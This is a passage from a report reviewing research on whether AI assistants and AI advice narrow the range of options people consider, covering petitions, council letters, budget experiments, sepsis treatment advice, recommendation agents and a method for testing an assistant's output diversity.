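The researchers assigned the chatbot at random, but the participants decided how much to use it. Someone with no strong view on the question may be more willing to let a chatbot answer it, which would produce neutral essays even if the chatbot changed nobody's position. The comparison also includes only 27 heavy users. The other 28 people who had the chatbot used it mainly for information or advice, or not at all. In a plot of the essays, theirs are spread out much like those of people without AI.

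This result is about the positions people expressed, so it is more relevant to options than the results on style. Even so, the loss of variety may be small. If the essays without AI were 30% neutral, 35% for and 35% against, the effective number of positions would be 2.99. With 51% neutral and the rest evenly split, it would be 2.81, a loss of about 6%. A neutral essay may also discuss more positions than a one-sided one, so the variety within each essay could rise.

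### Convergence towards one group's way of writing

AI rewriting can also make people sound like a particular kind of writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess facts about authors from their original texts, then tested the programs on versions that AI had rewritten. The guesses became less accurate, and the errors leaned in consistent directions. After rewriting, the programs mistook more speeches by Republican members of the US Congress for speeches by Democrats, and they overestimated authors' ages more often. The style had converged, but the result doesn't show whether the speakers' policies had.

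In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied Indian and American writers and found that AI suggestions pulled people's writing towards Western styles. Abdulhai and colleagues cite this as evidence that prose style is converging across cultures, though the loss of cultural nuance may also affect content.

A study with participants from one country would miss this kind of convergence. Indian writers could remain as different from one another as before while becoming more like Americans, and only the pooled texts would be less varied. The same could happen to the options people consider. If a model mostly suggests traffic measures that are common in American suburbs, it might lead residents of an Indian city to overlook measures that suit streets full of motorcycles and handcarts. To test this, researchers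 would have to compare what people in each place propose with and without the assistant.

### Ideas in research and art

Peer reviews offer a rare chance to compare content in real work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a large AI conference in 2026, each with one review that a detection program classified as human-written and one that it classified as AI-written. The reviewers had good reason to be careful because the conference banned AI-written reviews and senior colleagues could see their names.

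The two kinds of review raised different points about the same papers. Reviews by people were 58% more likely to list a lack of clarity as a weakness, and reviews by AI were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results. So AI changed the ideas in the reviews, but this alone doesn't show that the reviews became more alike. One review of each kind may raise a wider range of points than two reviews by people would. If AI wrote every review, the points that people tend to raise could become rare. The invented case of the sixth proposal has the same pattern.

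Evidence from outside experiments also suggests that ideas have narrowed. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but significant loss of diversity in the real-world studies they reviewed. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Hao and colleagues (2024), which found that AI increases individual scientists' output and citations but reduces the range of topics scientists study collectively. That narrowing may have little to do with help with writing, since scientists also use AI to analyse data and may choose topics with plenty of data.

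Results from visual art point the other way. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* covers creators who used text-to-image programs. After the release of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify, creators who used AI contributed new ideas faster than those who did not. At first, a small group using the closed program Midjourney supplied most of the new ideas, but open tools later brought in a wider range of contributors.

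The same thing could happen with letters to the council, although policy proposals differ from pictures. An assistant might lead residents who would otherwise never write to send a letter, and some may know about problems that regular correspondents don't. The council could then receive more proposals in total, even if any two letters were more alike. An experiment that compares equal numbers of people with and without AI would not measure that gain.

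## Testing for lost alternatives in public policy and workplace decisions

A petition website is a good place to check whether AI assistants bring new people into public debate. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025) argues that help with drafting would let people with limited literacy or confidence take part in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose public projects and choose among them. In 2023, Change.org, a website where anyone can start or sign a petition, added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable change in the number of people writing petitions. One possible reason is that most people who visit the site to start a petition have already decided to write one. The mix of people writing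 petitions may still have changed.

### AI drafts on a petition website

After six months of trials, Change.org gave the tool to everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October 2023, but Australians had to wait until December. That left eleven weeks in which the researchers could use Australia as a comparison:

effect of access = change in the three countries − change in Australia

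For example, if petitions became 60 words longer in the three countries and 10 words longer in Australia, the tool's estimated effect would be 50 words. This estimate is valid only if petitions in all four countries would have changed in the same way without the tool. Petition length, readability and success had followed parallel trends before the trials, and an analysis that added New Zealand and India to the comparison gave consistent results.

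When writers had access to the tool, the typical petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%, and became harder to read. Petitions also became more alike. The average cosine similarity between two petitions from the same country and week rose by 0.056, or 23%, from about 0.240, but the average distance (1 minus the similarity) fell by only 7%, from 0.760 to about 0.704.

These figures measure the effect of offering the tool. The effect could be larger if everyone used it. In the last of the eleven weeks, a detection program classified 68% of petitions from the three countries as AI-written, compared with 28% in Australia, where people could still use other AI programs.

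Some of the added similarity is surely a matter of style. Before the tool, the most common verbs in titles included "stop" and "let". The share of titles containing "implement" then rose from less than 1% to between 4% and 5%. Corpus and colleagues also sorted the petitions into 13 topics, such as education and criminal justice, and the mix barely changed. The relationship between topic and period had a strength of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1.

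But topics this broad could hide lost proposals, since a petition to close a street to through traffic and one to retime the lights would probably both count as community planning. Titles did become slightly less concrete, with the median score falling from 3.63 to 3.50, which hints at a loss. If "Put a crossing outside the school" becomes "Implement safer streets", the title gives a goal but no longer names an option. However, this result comes from comparing 2022 and early 2023 with 2024, without a control country, so other changes over those years could explain it.

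The researchers could test for lost proposals with data they already have. They had a language model summarize each petition's claim in one sentence so they could sort the petitions by topic. If those summaries also became more alike after October 2023, and did so less in Australia, style would be a much weaker explanation. The result would still cover only variety across the group, because a petition usually makes one demand.

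The tool did not detectably help petitions win support. Graduate students rated petitions from the AI period almost a full standard deviation higher for writing quality, and nearly as much higher for persuasiveness. Yet the estimated effect on the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days was −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), which is compatible with a moderate loss or a small gain. Among people who wrote two petitions, those who gained access in between were less likely to get a comment on the second one. But people who had access both times were also less likely to get one, so the decline is poor evidence that the tool did harm.

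Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may improve a petition's prose but not its substance, or that people do less to promote one they did not really write. Readers may also distrust text that sounds like AI. Support is a poor measure of variety, since a petition with three signatures may be the only one to propose a good solution.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recorded people's choices before and after they talked to a chatbot, whereas a petition doesn't record what its author thought before using an AI tool. They asked 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine being a mayor with leftover money to distribute. Participants divided it among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans, using whole numbers that added up to 100. They then discussed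 their budget with a chatbot and submitted a final version. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to respond as a radical conservative, a radical liberal or a neutral citizen, and did not tell participants which.

People moved money in the direction of the chatbot's politics, even when these were the opposite of their own. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

| | Schools | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
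|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In both groups, the changes for schools differed reliably from those of people who had the neutral chatbot, but some of the other changes did not. This is good evidence that a slanted chatbot can alter a decision about several competing aims, which a survey about one policy cannot show.

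Everyone had the same four boxes at the start and at the end, so the result is not evidence that people considered fewer options. A participant who cut welfare to zero would still have considered it and turned it down. Someone who wanted to repair the library or save the money had nowhere to enter that choice, with or without a chatbot. Holding the list of options constant makes people's priorities easy to compare, but it also means the design cannot detect a change in the list.

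Calculating the variety of the budget wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a Democrat starts with 25% of the budget in each category and then makes the average changes in the table's first row. The Democrat's priorities have changed a good deal, but the variety of spending has hardly changed, with the effective number of categories falling from 4 to about 3.9. The number of categories considered is still four.

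Participants could also have gained or lost options within a single box. Money for schools can pay for more teachers, free lunches or a new roof, and a participant might have thought of only one of these. The conversations may contain some evidence of such changes. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security or equality, which could affect which uses of the money came to mind, as in research on agenda-setting. Researchers could test this by replacing the boxes with blank lines and asking people to list possible uses of the money before and after the conversation.

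*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) has a similar limitation. It describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Participants received AI search results that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes to the system, and flattery affected them less. But attitudes to one system don't show whether people had thought of others, such as approval voting or proportional representation.

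### Disclosing a product defect

Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, examined the breadth of people's thinking more directly in a small pilot study of a workplace decision. Twenty-nine people explained what a company should do when it knows its product has a defect. The defect may already have harmed some customers, but the company fears that disclosing it publicly would lead to lawsuits, refunds and job losses. Some participants could not use AI, some could if they wished, and others had to consult a chatbot before answering in their own words.

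Three coders scored each answer on two measures without knowing which group it came from. The Perspective Diversity Index counts the kinds of viewpoint a person includes, such as those of lawyers, employees or engineers. The other measure counts the different arguments a person raises against their own position.

| | People | Perspective Diversity Index | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited | 10 | 0.87 | 1.47 |
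| AI optional | 10 | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| AI required | 9 | 2.30 | 1.96 |

The difference in perspectives, but not in counterarguments, was statistically significant. Most people in all three groups thought the company should disclose the defect. If the result holds up, a chatbot can broaden what people consider without changing their decision.

The study is too small to establish that. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the gap in perspectives between the group required to use AI and the group prohibited from using it runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.8. A study of this size would also usually miss a difference in counterarguments unless it was very large. Choi recruited the three groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so people who signed up for a task that required AI may already have differed from the others. The group with optional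 AI adds little evidence, because six of the seven people who described their AI use said they had used none.

The task also encouraged breadth, because everyone was told to consider different stakeholders, risks, counterarguments and perspectives, and was then asked a question about each. Anyone who pasted those questions into a chatbot would probably have got back a list with the same headings. An employee who asks a chatbot to draft a memo recommending disclosure doesn't ask for other perspectives, and might get back only a well-argued case for disclosure.

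The coders did not count the actions each answer proposed, which is the biggest problem for the question of lost alternatives. A company that decides to disclose could recall every unit, offer free repairs, warn only the customers at greatest risk, or go to the regulator first, but an answer that listed all four would not have scored any higher for it. The average also does not show how much answers varied across the group. That variety could have fallen if the chatbot reminded all nine people of the same legal and technical concerns. Coding the same answers again would easily fill both gaps, though a larger study with random assignment would be more useful.

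### The shortage of experiments on policy proposals

Very few experiments seem to have asked citizens or officials to list policy proposals with and without an assistant, and most research on AI in government is about other things. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland answered questions about documents and analysed data. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025), from the Public Service Research Group, draws on research with 37 senior Australian public servants about current and future uses of AI. Such research can reveal participants' hopes and worries, but not ideas that none of them had.

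*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compares human researchers' recommendations on Chinese social security with those of two models. It suggests that people should define the problem, have AI generate diverse options, and then judge them. This division of work is reasonable, but comparing people with models can't show what people would propose after reading a model's list.

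The evidence is better on which proposals models offer. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, a researcher describes asking four chatbots about nine environmental problems and finding that they favoured cautious, incremental solutions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) studied where such preferences come from. For eight families of openly available models, it compared the versions trained only to predict text with the versions that developers had trained further to be helpful. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 64 variants of one question, such as what the best concrete solution to the climate crisis is.

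Further training made some solutions much more common and others, such as social and political approaches and alternative economic systems, much rarer. It multiplied the large models' odds of mentioning renewable energy by about 45. Peter and colleagues describe this as almost 50 times more likely, but the multiplier applies to odds, not probability. If a model originally mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, it would now do so in about 92%, which is less than five times as often.

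Nuclear power also went missing, but several newer commercial models mentioned it often. Which options go missing therefore depends on the model, so a list of one model's omissions may be wrong for its successor.

Models also respond differently from the public to existing proposals. US federal agencies must publish drafts of most new rules and invite comments from anyone. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared real comments on 558 sets of proposals with comments that models wrote on the same sets. The table shows the results for one model, GPT-5 mini, as shares of all claims in the comments.

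| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changing the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Part of the gap may come from the task. Spangher and colleagues sum up their test as asking how a proposed rule should change, and a model that answers this literally will suggest changes. People who dislike a rule may also be more likely to comment than people who are content with it. But someone using an assistant to respond to a consultation might well ask the same question, and the draft could then leave out the option of withdrawing the rule. Such omissions can matter because agencies sometimes adopt commenters' wording. When an agency added a provision to a final rule, some wording from 26% of the related comments appeared in it.

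### A worked example: what to do about homelessness

Peter and colleagues repeated their test on responses to rising homelessness and poverty, and found large shifts in both directions in how often options appeared. The table illustrates these shifts for four options, assuming that each originally appeared in 10% of a model's answers. Each new share comes from multiplying the original odds, 1 to 9, by the measured change. An answer can mention several options, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100%.

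| Option | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers before | Share of answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 27 | 10% | 75% |
| Retraining for work | 11 | 10% | 55% |
| Reform of landlords' rights and duties | 0.045 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | 0.037 | 10% | 0.4% |

If 1,000 residents each asked the model once, about 750 would read about basic income and about five would read about landlords. Basic income and retraining both treat the problem as poor people's lack of money, while limits on evictions or rent increases would restrict what property owners can do. Pension reform could also give poor people more money, so it doesn't fit this pattern, and avoiding conflict with the powerful is too simple an explanation for the models' answers.

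The numbers depend on how residents ask. The climate questions were requests for the best or most promising solution, often in a single sentence, and the homelessness questions followed the same format. A resident who asked for ten measures might well find landlord reform among them. An inline suggestion is more like the one-sentence answer, because it has room for one idea and appears before the writer has asked for alternatives.

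Suppose the council publishes a plan for a retraining centre and asks for comments, and a resident asks an assistant how to improve the plan. Based on the results for federal rules, the assistant will probably draft a comment requesting wider eligibility, a clearer timetable and an annual report. All three may be sensible, but none addresses whether the council should open the centre at all. It could instead spend the money on legal help for tenants facing eviction, buy flats for people leaving shelters, or pay off small rent debts before anyone loses a home. The draft is also unlikely to include the experience of someone who completed a training course, found a job and still could not afford a deposit.

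Whether the assistant also keeps residents from considering these options depends on what they would have thought of without it. A tenant who has just received an eviction notice needs no help to think of landlords. A homeowner who has not rented for 30 years might not think of them with or without an assistant, in which case the assistant has removed no option and may have added basic income. The people most likely to lose an option are those who would have thought of it after a few minutes.

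## Testing for lost alternatives in medical, consumer and personal decisions

In most experiments on medical, consumer and personal decisions, people read an AI recommendation before deciding, or an AI agent (a program that acts on a person's behalf) decides for them. Neither involves writing, so the results apply to writing assistants only indirectly. Most of the researchers also showed participants every option, so nobody could fail to think of one. These experiments can still show whether AI makes people's choices more alike, and some give good evidence that having fewer options can be an improvement.

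### Treatments for sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall too low. Physicians have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Each case came with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five experts had rated every treatment beforehand, and one to four per case received the top rating.

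The advice came from a system that finds the 100 past patients who most resemble the current one and compares how many died after each treatment. This system is not a language model. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three treatments to consider, or one to three treatments to avoid. Nearly every physician also decided one case without advice.

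| Advice | Chose a treatment the AI named: without advice | With advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 8.0% | 26.8% | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 15.6% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 10.2% | 4.6% | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Without advice, physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. None of the three kinds of advice changed that rate by a statistically significant amount, although physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of treatments to avoid.

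About 38 physicians decided each case without advice. Each chose one treatment, and together they chose an average of 7.7 distinct treatments per case, so this figure measures variety across the group. Sivaraman and colleagues do not give the same count for physicians who had advice. Their supplement shows only how much more or less often physicians chose each treatment. The individual responses are public, so the missing count would be easy to calculate.

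The rise from 15.6% to 38.5% could make physicians' choices less varied or more varied, depending on the list. In the three cases with a good list of options, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment rose from 29.7% to 57.2%. In the three with a poor list, it rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. Suppose there are two listed treatments and six others, and choices are split evenly within each group. The effective number of treatments, a measure of variety, then falls from 8.0 to 6.3 with the good list and rises from 6.4 to 7.9 with the poor one. The poor list increases variety in this example because it draws physicians to treatments that hardly any of them would otherwise choose, and that they probably have good reason to avoid.

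Many physicians partly followed the single recommendation by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with one more vasopressor. When the recommendation was good, the share choosing a neighbouring treatment fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. When it was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, and these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be top-rated than those further away. The rise is not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes is.

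In one case, a woman had a kidney infection, and some physicians chose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if she did not respond. The share who chose this plan was 24 percentage points higher with the AI's recommendation than without advice. The AI could not have recommended it, because its list contained no conditional plans. One case is weak evidence, but it resembles what happened when a student turned an awkward suggestion about road networks into an article about city planning. A suggestion can lead people to an option it doesn't contain, provided they stop to think about why it seems wrong.

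### Letting an agent choose

When an agent picks a film or books a restaurant, its user doesn't have to consider any options. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied how this affects the variety of choices. Their first study used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. For each person, a language model chose 50 times between two pages the person already followed, and the researchers compared its picks with random picks from the same pairs.

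A generic agent, which knew nothing about the person, chose more popular pages (d = 0.21) and spread its choices less evenly across topics (d = 0.21). A personalised agent, which was given a description of the person, favoured popular pages less strongly (d = 0.08) but narrowed the range of topics more (d = 0.31). These effects are small, and neither agent could have introduced the person to anything new.

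The second study is a better test because it compares agents with people choosing from the same catalogue. Each of 348 participants picked 10 to 15 films from a list of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. Agents then picked the same number of items, either all at once or one at a time. The personalised agents worked from a summary of the participant's past ChatGPT messages. The table shows, in standard deviations, how their choices differed from the participants' choices.

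| Agent | How unusual the choices were | Spread across genres | Difference in content between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, all at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Generic, one at a time | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Personalised, all at once | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Personalised, one at a time | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The generic agent that chose everything at once produced a more varied list than people did, although the paper's subtitle refers to a loss of both distinctiveness and diversity. The personalised agent's choices were more unusual than people's but slightly less varied in content.

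Matz and colleagues measured how unusual a choice was by its popularity. This doesn't measure variety across the group, since a thousand people could all choose the same obscure film. The generic agent had no information about its users, so the films it gave two people would differ only by chance or because of the length of the list. Each person would then get a more varied list while the group watched fewer different films, as in the example of the four neighbours.

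Inline suggestions usually appear one at a time, so the effect of choosing items singly is relevant to them. An agent that picks twelve films together can balance a comedy with a documentary. The generic agent that picked films one at a time could not do this because it had no record of its earlier choices. A writing assistant has the earlier text, but if it offers only the best next sentence each time, its suggestions may not cover different options.

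Matz and colleagues also varied the order in which participants saw the catalogue: random, ranked by a generic model or ranked for the individual. The order had no detectable effect on how varied people's choices were. This is reassuring about AI rankings when people can easily browse the whole list. A person writing a letter has no such list, so they may not see an option that the assistant leaves out.

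### A prediction with two choices

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The prediction is final before the participant chooses.

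| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more, whatever Box B contains. Yet in the first experiment, 41% of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random process. Neither experiment involved a real prediction, and the researchers had fixed the supposed one in advance.

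This is good evidence that belief in a prediction changes what people choose, but not that they consider fewer options, because everyone had the same two options on the screen. Naito and Shirado use "narrowing" to mean considering fewer possible outcomes. A person who is sure that the AI is right will disregard two of the four outcomes, $4 and $0, in which it is wrong, and compare only $3 with $1.

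Even this narrower claim is an inference from people's choices, and some of the other results fit it poorly. On average, participants in the second experiment thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time. If they treated their own choice as a sign of what it had predicted, taking only Box B would be worth 0.62 × $3, or $1.86, and taking both would be worth $1 + 0.38 × $3, or $2.14. Taking only Box B is worth more only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Some participants may have thought it was that accurate, but those who took one box and those who took both had similar beliefs on average. Several people who took only Box B also explained that they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected, so they had considered that it might be wrong.

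The third experiment included a career decision. A job seeker has finished interviewing at one company, which uses AI to predict whether candidates will interview elsewhere and makes offers only to those predicted not to. The company has made its final decision, but the job seeker doesn't know it yet and must accept or decline an interview at a second company. Across this and two other hypothetical scenarios, participants gave up the extra opportunity in 27% of answers when an AI had made the prediction, compared with 11% when there was no prediction. The figure was 37% when a human expert had made the prediction, so the effect is not unique to AI. Someone who declines the interview loses a possible job but has still considered that option.

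### Shopping, savings and other personal decisions

Shopping data can show some of the options people consider outside the laboratory. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. The recommendations steered shoppers. When the AI had named a specific product at a store and the person opened product pages there within a day, they saw a product from their own conversation 44% of the time. The rate was 1.5% when their page visits were compared with a similar answer given to someone else.

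The shoppers also looked at two or more products in 31.4% of these visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits to the same stores. The share of visits that included at least two products the AI had not named was about the same in both groups. Shoppers therefore seem to have looked at the named product in addition to others more often than instead of them. Iannelli and Ai, who work at Scrunch AI, did not assign anyone to use an assistant, and people may ask for recommendations when they already want to compare products. Their figures also would not show whether a shopper looked at one recommended product instead of one they would have found alone.

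The chat format itself can feel restrictive. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and some complained that they saw fewer options at a time than in an ordinary search. Shoppers can make up for this by browsing the store afterwards. Someone using an assistant to write to the council about cut-through traffic would have to look up what other towns have done, which takes more effort than browsing products.

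An experiment on pensions shows that the length of a recommendation can affect how many options people choose. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. The participants then saw a portfolio from an AI model, either a cautious one with ten products or a riskier one with seven, and could revise their own. Those who saw the shorter portfolio ended up with 0.84 fewer products on average, a little over a quarter of the three-product difference between the recommendations.

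Choi and colleagues found no detectable change in how concentrated people's money was, which they measured by adding up the squares of each product's share (1 divided by the effective number at q = 2). The lost products may therefore have been small holdings. People could also still see all eleven products. Because everyone received advice, the study compares a shorter recommendation with a longer one, not advice with no advice.

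The experiment may also exaggerate how similar the advice would be in ordinary use. The researchers asked each model for a portfolio 100 times and showed participants its most common answer, which came up 32 times with one model and 16 times with the other. Employees who asked for themselves would have received a wider range of portfolios, so convergence would be weaker, at least with these 2024 models.

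Other experiments on personal advice also limit participants to fixed choices, like the task that gave imaginary mayors four budget boxes. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes personal finance scenarios with four or five choices each. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Talking with ChatGPT or another person did not change how much they gave. The conversations could have led someone to think of a different charity or of giving later, but the task offered neither option.

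Menus also tend to leave out the option of not deciding yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice became less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. The money made people withhold answers more often, with or without AI, so higher stakes may offer some protection. The questions had correct answers, but something similar could happen with personal decisions.

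Suppose an exhausted employee asks an assistant to draft a resignation letter and gets a polished one within seconds. The employee could also ask for shorter hours, a transfer or unpaid leave, or wait a month before deciding. A questionnaire that offered only "resign" and "stay" would miss most of these alternatives, so a researcher would have to ask the employee to list their options.

### When fewer options are better

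The sepsis experiment is a clear case where more variety is not better. A patient receives one course of treatment at a time, so they don't benefit if 38 physicians would choose eight different ones, especially if only two would give them the best chance. If advice led every physician to choose one of those two, the group's choices would vary much less and patients would benefit.

An assistant that filters options can help even when it removes a good one. For example, if a person faces ten options, three of them good, and cannot tell which, picking at random gives a 30% chance of a good one. If an assistant removes six options, including one of the good ones, two of the remaining four are good and the chance rises to 50%. But someone who would have recognised the removed option as good may be worse off. A group whose members all use the same assistant may also be worse off, if the group needs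 at least one of them to propose that option.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested such a filter with 1,600 people. The participants played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 squares and the player puts out one burning square per turn. An AI scored each burning square from 0 to 1 according to how useful it would be to put it out. Leaving aside a small random adjustment, players could choose a square only if

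score of the square ≥ best score − ε

Players can choose any burning square when ε is 1, but must take the AI's top-ranked square when it is 0. They did best with ε at around 0.1, scoring about 30% better than people who chose freely. They also did 2.3% better than the AI playing alone, so giving people a few good options worked slightly better than giving them no choice.

This was possible because the game had one goal, a complete list of possible actions, and an AI that played much better than people did. A square unavailable on one turn could also become available on the next. By contrast, residents who write to the council disagree about goals, since some care most about safety and others about getting to work on time, and nobody has a complete list of measures. An assistant that removed "poor" options from their letters would also be deciding whose goals count.

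Fewer options can also save effort, which is reason enough to accept a shorter list when little depends on the choice. Someone who wants a decent film for the evening may be glad to see three suggestions instead of 150, even if the best film is not among them. Hauser and Wernerfelt model this trade-off between saving effort and finding the best option.

*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, notes that weighing options becomes harder as their number grows and suggests that AI can help by organising them. Its evidence is self-reports from staff of a university computing department who used such a system. The sepsis experiment suggests that the number of options may not be the main problem. Six physicians described confusion or discomfort when the AI proposed very different treatments, and five of them had seen a list of only two or three options.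 One called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Eight physicians said the AI added to their burden, and none of the eight had been given just one recommendation. There were few such comments, and physicians with the list chose about as well as they did unaided. But the comments imply that an assistant offering several options should also explain when each one makes sense.

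Even where convergence helps today's patients, it may make treatment harder to improve later. The sepsis system estimates the risk of each treatment from similar patients who received different treatments. If every physician followed its recommendation, new records would contain hardly any patients who had received anything else. A better treatment or a mistake in the recommendation could then go unnoticed. Hospitals could avoid this by testing alternatives in clinical trials instead of relying on physicians to disagree.

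## Testing a particular assistant before and after people use it

An assistant's effect on the options people consider depends on its model, its hidden instructions and how it presents suggestions. Developers often change all three, so published experiments are only a rough guide to any particular product. A developer, or a council that plans to offer residents help with their letters, can test the assistant itself in two stages. First, without involving users, the tester collects many of the assistant's suggestions on the same question and checks whether they overlap more than the ideas of people working independently. Then the tester runs a randomised study of people writing with and without the assistant.

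### Stage one: sampling the assistant

Azad and Baten designed a test of this kind. The comparison with people is essential because people repeat one another too. If most residents would ask for speed bumps anyway, an assistant that usually suggests speed bumps may add little to the overlap. The test uses two quantities:

Δ = max(0, κ_A − κ_H)

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H)

Here κ_H is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between two answers people wrote without AI, and κ_A is the average similarity between two of the model's answers to the same question. Δ is the extra overlap from the model, and ρ is the ratio of the model's variety to people's. When ρ is 1 or more, Δ is 0, which Azad and Baten call parity.

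For letters to the council, the simplest measure of similarity is 1 if two proposals are for the same option and 0 if they are not. κ is then the chance that two randomly chosen proposals are for the same option, and 1/κ is the effective number of options at q = 2. The table gives an invented example.

| Proposal | People writing alone | Assistant's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bumps | 40% | 70% |
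| Camera | 25% | 20% |
| Road closure | 20% | 10% |
| No change | 10% | 0% |
| New timings for the lights | 5% | 0% |

Summing the squared shares gives κ_H = 0.275 for people and κ_A = 0.54 for the assistant, so Δ is 0.265 and ρ is about 0.63. The effective number of options is 3.6 for people and 1.9 for the assistant.

Azad and Baten tried their test on short stories, unusual uses for objects, and slogans for a new smartphone. They compared people's answers with 50 answers per question from each of three models, which they told to give one answer at a time. The table shows ρ when they measured similarity with embeddings.

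| | Stories | Unusual uses | Slogans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Every model fell short of parity on every task. Claude was the most varied of the three on stories and slogans but the least varied on unusual uses, so a good score on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a good score on another. When the researchers instead checked whether two answers to the unusual uses task expressed the same underlying use, the models scored 0.87, 0.72 and 0.94, which is still below parity but much closer to it. A test of options should use this second kind of measure.

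Azad and Baten conclude that 50 answers are enough, because the average similarity hardly changed as they went from 40 answers to 50. This is limited evidence, since random pairs from a small subsample have the same expected similarity as random pairs from the whole pool, and the average would stay level even if the pool were too small. The confidence intervals are more informative. For GPT-5.4's slogans, the interval for ρ runs from 0.10 to 0.28, which is wide but still far below parity. Checking for rare options takes more suggestions. An option that the assistant suggests 2% of the time has a 36% chance of being absent from 50 suggestions, but only a 2% chance of being absent from 200.

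The framework also includes a formula for what overlap costs a user:

cost = γ × (1 − exp(−XΔ))

where γ is the value of having a distinctive answer and X is the number of other people using the same model. With ten other users, the cost ranged from 73% to 96% of γ across the nine combinations of model and task. The formula suits slogans, which lose their value when competitors have similar ones. It suits letters to a council poorly, because a resident loses nothing when a neighbour asks for the same camera, and may even gain support. What matters to the council is whether any proposals have gone missing.

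ρ cannot reveal that. If the assistant suggested five entirely different measures in the same proportions as people's five, ρ would be exactly 1, although none of the residents' own ideas would be among them. The tester should therefore also list the options that people propose and the assistant does not, and the reverse.

Testing inline suggestions also requires varying the text given to the model. Azad and Baten gave the model the same instructions each time, but an inline assistant responds to whatever the writer has typed, and different openings may lead to different suggestions. A tester could collect unfinished letters from 200 people writing alone, cut each one off at the writer's first long pause, and request one suggestion for each. Requesting 200 continuations of the same opening, such as "The council should", would probably exaggerate how much the suggestions overlap.

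### What sampling cannot predict

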